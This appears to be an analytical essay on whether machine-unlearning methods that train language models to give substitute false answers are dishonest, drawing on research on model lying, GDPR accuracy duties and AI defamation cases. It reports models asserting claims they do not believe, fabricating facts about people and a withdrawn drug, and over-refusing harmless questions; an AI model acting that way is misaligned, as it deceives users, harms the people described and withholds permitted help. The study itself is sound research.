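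An honest mistake is a false statement that the speaker believes. The model that lost the fact could be making one, provided it also relies on "Berlin" in related tasks, such as naming the German state Wattenbach came from. The model that still stores "Rantzau" doesn't fit this description, because it has the right answer available.

In medicine, confabulation means filling a gap in memory with an invented memory, without intending to deceive. The term fits a model that has lost a fact and guesses an answer whenever asked, but not a model that still stores the fact, because that model has no gap to fill.

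The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for speech made without concern for whether it is true. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models. A model that fabricates answers after unlearning could fit the description whether or not it still knows the correct answer, as long as its claims don't depend on what it holds to be true.

*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) treats a false answer as a lie when the model knows the true one and has an incentive to give another, either because a prompt tells it to lie or because lying serves some other goal, such as selling a product. By this definition, a model that no longer stores Wattenbach's birthplace can't lie about it. The model that still stores it meets the knowledge condition, but no prompt gives it a reason to say "Berlin". Its only incentive came from training, where the loss fell as "Berlin"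 became more likely.

Researchers disagree about whether training can give a language model intentions. The biologists Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu define a model's bullshit by its designers' intent, because they think AI has no beliefs in any meaningful sense. Liang and colleagues attribute to the model an "effective intent", based on the outcomes it prioritizes, and an "effective belief", based on how it represents reality internally.

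### Comparing claims with beliefs

Liang and colleagues turn Frankfurt's idea into a measure, the Bullshit Index:

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|.$$

For each statement, p is the probability the model gives that it is true when answering in multiple-choice form, and the claim y is 1 if the model asserts the statement in its ordinary reply and 0 if it denies it. The correlation r between p and y ranges from −1 to 1. The model's claims are nearly unrelated to its beliefs when the index is near 1 and closely related to them when it is near 0. In the latter case, a positive r indicates sincerity and a negative r indicates lying.

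With invented numbers, suppose the statements name four possible birthplaces, and the model gives 0.85 to the town it believes in and 0.05 to each of the others:

| Town it believes in | Towns it asserts | r | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin | Berlin only | 1.00 | 0 |
| Rantzau | Berlin only | −0.33 | 0.67 |
| Rantzau | Every town except Rantzau | −1.00 | 0 |

The model in the first row is making an honest mistake. The model in the second row gives the same answer, but its claims are mostly unconnected to its beliefs. The model in the third row denies exactly what it believes, which counts as lying. The formula gives no value for a model that says yes to every town, as Sun and colleagues' relabeled model did, because its claims never vary, but saying yes regardless of the question is still a clear case of indifference.

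The index would be hard to apply to relabeled models because it measures beliefs through multiple-choice answers, which relabeling also changes. In Sun and colleagues' test, the model favored the planted option even though some knowledge of the true one remained.

Training can lead a model to make claims it doesn't believe, even without false training answers. Liang and colleagues tested Llama-3 8B as a shopping assistant before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trained it to satisfy users. When the assistant had no information about a feature the user wanted, it claimed the product had the feature 20.9% of the time before this training and 84.5% after. When it had information that the feature was missing, the rate rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. Its multiple-choice answers suggested that it hadn't become equally confused about the facts. The study didn't test unlearning,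 but relabeling trains a model more directly to make false claims.

### The developer's part

The developer's knowledge is easier to establish than the model's. In AltPO and CiPO, the developer deliberately requests false answers. In the Harry Potter method, the developer doesn't request them but can foresee from the model's sample answers that it will make some up.

Hicks and colleagues, whose work Liang and colleagues discuss, distinguish "soft" bullshit, which is said without concern for the truth, from "hard" bullshit, which is meant to mislead the audience about the speaker's motives. This distinction is a problem for the privacy argument, because a developer who chooses a plausible falsehood over a refusal so that nobody notices the deletion has a hidden motive, even if the model has none.

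A public notice that the model invents answers about some deleted subjects would reduce the deception. But it wouldn't help a user who asks about Wattenbach unless the developer also named the subjects, which would reveal what was deleted.

### The definition of honest unlearning

*Unlearners Can Lie*, which appeared at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, gives the most direct argument that substitute answers are dishonest. Its standard is that a model should remain useful and honest on retained subjects. On forgotten subjects, the model should lose the knowledge, acknowledge that it lacks it, and continue to do so when someone rephrases or repeats the question.

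The definition classes three behaviors on the forget set as dishonest:

1. The model confidently reproduces the forgotten knowledge.
2. It makes up an explanation or a false substitute for that knowledge.
3. It declines to answer or expresses uncertainty, then abandons that position after a rewording or a mild follow-up question.

The second item excludes relabeling by definition. The researchers name Eldan and Russinovich's method as an example and argue that invented answers mislead users more than stated uncertainty does. They didn't test this claim. The nine methods they tested were one form of refusal training, three methods that scramble the model's internal representations, and five based on gradient ascent or NPO. None used replacement answers, so the experiments can't show how often relabeled models deceive people or whether users believe them.

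The claim is still plausible, because "I don't know" gives a user a reason to look elsewhere, while a fabricated answer such as "Berlin" appears to settle the question. An experiment could test this by showing people one reply or the other and recording whether they check it and what they believe afterwards.

The definition is also in tension with its stated aim, which is for a model to reflect its state of knowledge truthfully after unlearning. A model that has lost "Rantzau" and fully learned "Berlin" reflects that state when it answers "Berlin", yet the answer is dishonest under the second item. A retrained model that guesses would also count as dishonest. Supporters can reply that honesty includes recognizing the limits of one's knowledge, but then the standard requires more than sincerity.

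*Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* sets a similar goal, which it calls "honest ignorance", and adds that a model choosing from a list should rank the true answer neither consistently first nor consistently last. If the true answer always came last, anyone could recover it by picking the option the model ranked lowest. This is a particular risk for AltPO, which trains the model to make the true answer less likely.

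### Four cases

The harm from a false answer depends on who relies on it and whom it affects. A false answer about Harry Potter might mislead a reader checking a plot or a student writing an essay. The likely harm is wasted time or a bad grade, and the answer is easy to check against the novels. However, invented answers about a novel often include claims about real people, as when the unlearned Llama-2 credited a fictitious series to Sarah Pinborough. A refusal would also serve a copyright holder who wants the books out of the model at least as well as a false description of them.

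When a model fabricates an answer about a private person, an employer, landlord or neighbor might rely on it, and few other sources exist to contradict it. The person described bears most of the harm, although they didn't ask the question and may never see the reply. In some cases, that person will have asked for the deletion, and the false answer will result from their request. A wrong birthplace may do no damage, but an invented criminal conviction could make someone lose a job.

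The third case, from *Unlearners Can Lie*, concerns Vioxx (rofecoxib), a painkiller that Merck withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The researchers consider it essential to remove such knowledge from a model. After unlearning with RMU, which scrambles internal representations, a model gave an invented description of the drug. After unlearning with NPO, it repeated abnormal tokens.

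Patients and doctors might rely on the description, and a patient could be hurt. A refusal or even gibberish would be safer, since either would send the patient to a pharmacist. The example also raises doubts about whether a model should forget the drug at all, because a patient who finds an old packet needs to know that Merck withdrew it and why. The example shows that a false answer can be dangerous in medicine, but not that relabeling would produce this one, because RMU doesn't train on substitute answers.

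The case for false answers is strongest for dangerous technical knowledge. Someone trying to build a weapon may waste time on a false answer, and a plausible one gives them less reason to look elsewhere than a refusal would. But the same model also answers students, laboratory staff and emergency workers. A wrong statement about which substances are safe to store together could injure someone with no bad intent, and the developer usually can't tell these users apart. A determined attacker can also check an answer against other sources. The benefit depends on the true knowledge being hard to recover from the model, and the relearning experiments give little reason to expect that.

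Relabeling is also harder to apply to a technical field than to a person. *Unlearners Can Lie* argues that substitution methods depend on narrow structures tied to particular names and don't extend naturally to broad subjects like those in WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Eldan and Russinovich had a similar doubt about non-fiction.

### Accuracy and erasure in data protection law

In Europe, a false statement about a living person can also be a legal problem. Article 5(1)(d) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. This duty is separate from the right to erasure and applies whether or not anyone has asked for a deletion.

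*Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), a report by Ireland's Data Protection Commission, defines personal data as any information about a living person who is identified or identifiable. It lists altering data and erasing it as separate kinds of processing. By these definitions, relabeling looks more like alteration than erasure, because the model still outputs a statement about a named person.

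Relabeling could satisfy the erasure duty if it removed the true fact from the model. If the fact remained, the developer would only have hidden it. Even if the fact were gone, the developer would have replaced it with a false statement about the same person. That doesn't satisfy the accuracy duty, since correcting data means replacing it with something true. An answer that declines to give a birthplace avoids this problem because it makes no claim about where the person was born.

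This is an inference from the legal definitions, not a ruling on relabeling. The GDPR judges accuracy in light of the purpose of the processing, so a company might argue that it never offered the model as a source of facts about individuals. It might also point to a disclaimer, a defense that the privacy organization noyb rejects in a case about a false biography.

In March 2025, noyb (2025) filed a complaint against OpenAI with Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who isn't a public figure. Holmen had asked ChatGPT who he was. ChatGPT replied that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to murder the third, and had been sentenced to 21 years in prison. He had never been accused of a crime. The reply correctly gave his hometown, Trondheim, and the number and sex of his children, which made the story easier to believe.

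The complaint alleges that OpenAI breached its duty of accuracy. It asks the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model to stop giving inaccurate results about Holmen, and it also suggests a fine. The case concerns an ordinary fabrication, not unlearning, but relabeling also relies on fine-tuning. The difference is that the training targets in the requested remedy would have to lead to accurate answers.

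The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that noyb had released a screenshot but not the full conversation, so earlier messages might have influenced the reply. Its journalists couldn't reproduce the claims with ChatGPT or four other chatbots. According to noyb, ChatGPT's memory of previous chats was off at the time.

As of November 2026, noyb still listed the case as pending, and the most recent entry in the case record was from June 2025. Ireland's Data Protection Commission had become the lead authority. The complaint had opposed this, arguing that OpenAI's Dublin office had no real power over the model.

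Some of noyb's arguments would apply directly to relabeling. *AI hallucinations* (2025), noyb's statement about the case, describes an earlier complaint about a public figure's wrong date of birth. OpenAI had replied that it could block the date for certain prompts but not correct it. noyb objects that the false data remains in the system and that the GDPR covers data a company holds internally as well as data it shares. If regulators accept this, a relabeled model that still stores the true birthplace would fail the erasure duty even if it never revealed the birthplace, and its false answer would separately breach the accuracy duty.

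### Defamation

Defamation law covers fewer false answers, because a statement has to damage someone's reputation, which a false birthplace such as "Born in Berlin" would rarely do. Courts also require that the statement reached somebody other than the person it describes.

In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Delaware judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss a defamation suit by the activist and filmmaker Robby Starbuck, who alleges that Google's AI tools invented accusations of serious crimes against him. He says he first alerted the company to false statements in December 2023, and Google doesn't argue that the statements are true. It argues that Starbuck hasn't given enough facts to show that they reached other people or harmed him, or that Google acted with the necessary state of mind.

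The July 2026 decision lets the case continue but doesn't find that Google defamed anyone. Judge Adams applied a lenient standard for early dismissal, and for this motion Google accepted that an AI's output can be defamatory. Claims Journal (2026) reported that the ruling left open new legal questions, including one raised by Starbuck's claim that Google had deliberately built a bias against him into its model. Starbuck based that claim on the chatbot's output.

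In the United States, a public figure suing for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Relabeling could make that easier to prove. A company can say it didn't know about an accusation that its model invented without being trained to. If the accusation came from a set of substitute answers, the training file would show that the developer had asked for something false. The developer might still not have read the file, and a relabeled model also invents claims that appear nowhere in its training data. But routinely generating false statements about real people without checking them could itself look reckless.

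### The costs of refusal

Defenders of relabeling can reply that a model trained to refuse may decline a question while still knowing the answer. In the *Unlearners Can Lie* experiments, a model trained to refuse with Yuan and colleagues' answer-preservation loss often declined questions but still did well on multiple-choice questions about the same material. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) reports a similar weakness on TOFU, where the same refusal method scored 61 out of 100 for forgetting when used alone and over 80 when combined with a method that smooths the model's attention.

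Replacing a fabricated answer with a refusal doesn't automatically make a model honest. If the model still stores the answer, "I don't know" is also false. By the definition of lying that requires knowledge, it is as close to a lie as a fabricated birthplace such as "Berlin" from the same model. It is less harmful because it doesn't give the user a false birthplace, and "I can't discuss this person" would avoid the falsehood altogether.

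Some models also abandon a refusal when someone asks again. *Unlearners Can Lie* reports how often models declined questions about hazardous biology once, and how often they declined both the question and a follow-up:

| Method | Declined once | Declined twice |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| RMU, then refusal training | 63.4% | 26.2% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% |
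| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.3% | 63.0% |

ReVa trains a model's internal activity rather than its words. Its developers took 20 prompts that an RMU-trained model had declined, extracted the pattern of activity associated with declining, and trained the model to produce that pattern when it read material it had been trained to forget. This took about 6 minutes, compared with 211 for the refusal method with answer preservation. On multiple-choice questions, however, the model with RMU and ReVa chose "I don't know" only 7% of the time.

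Choosing "I don't know" isn't always a sign of ignorance. Models trained with gradient ascent or NPO often picked it when it was the last option, but they picked the last option about as often when the researchers replaced it with "I like the weather in California." When the researchers shuffled the options, the NPO model chose each of these sentences slightly less often than the 20% expected from random guessing.

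Refusals can also spread to questions the model should answer. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* tests this on invented people with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that takes both images and text. Its method gives a frozen copy of the model a prompt saying that the information is unavailable, then trains the working model to imitate the copy's predictions. It removes the forgotten answer from those predictions so that the copy can't teach it again. Separate terms lower the probability of the true answer and preserve retained knowledge. Removing one part at a time had these effects:

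| Version | Refusal quality, out of 5 | Forced-choice accuracy on forgotten facts | Retained accuracy | Retained questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.42 | 15.8% | 62.3% | 1.2% |
| No suppression of the true answer | 4.10 | 50.0% | 49.2% | 0.5% |
| No refusal training | 1.09 | 58.3% | 60.2% | 0% |
| No retain training | 5.00 | 8.3% | 2.2% | 100% |

Random guessing would score 25% on the forced-choice questions. Without suppression, the model refused politely but still retained many of the answers. Without retain training, it scored perfectly on refusal quality by declining everything. The full method avoided both problems on these questions. On the benchmark's separate test set, however, its multiple-choice accuracy fell only from 61% to 40%, meaning much of the knowledge was still accessible.

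Part of the cost of refusal comes from the loss function. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, calculated how strongly two losses push on the logits when the target token has probability q:

$$\text{KL: } 2(1-q), \qquad \text{Jensen–Shannon: } q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q}.$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is a symmetric and bounded relative of KL divergence. If the first word of a refusal has a probability of 0.001, the gradient has a size of about 2.0 under KL and about 0.007 under Jensen–Shannon. A retain term that compares the model with its original version has zero gradient at the start of training, because the model hasn't changed yet. It therefore can't offset the large initial gradient from the refusal under KL, whereas under Jensen–Shannon both gradients start small and grow together.

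Singh and colleagues used this loss to train Llama-3.2 3B to answer "No idea", because they didn't want to replace facts with possible hallucinations. On their set of less prominent facts, the model gave none of the forgotten answers to any of several rewordings of each question. Later training on other subjects recovered little. The side effects were smaller than in many earlier refusal experiments, but the model still refused 4.2% of harmless questions on neighboring subjects, and 9.0% on the worst-affected topic.

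Refusal training also needs questions to refuse. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* gives this as a reason not to use refusal training on plain-text datasets. *Unlearners Can Lie* solves the problem by using a reasoning model to convert the text into questions and answers, which adds work.

The drawbacks of refusal matter most where a false answer does little harm. A developer could reasonably prefer a model that invents Harry Potter plots to one that also refuses questions about other fantasy novels, especially if users know that the model has forgotten the Harry Potter books. But a false answer about a private person or a medicine, if believed, can lead to someone losing a job or their health, which is worse than the second search that an unnecessary refusal usually requires.
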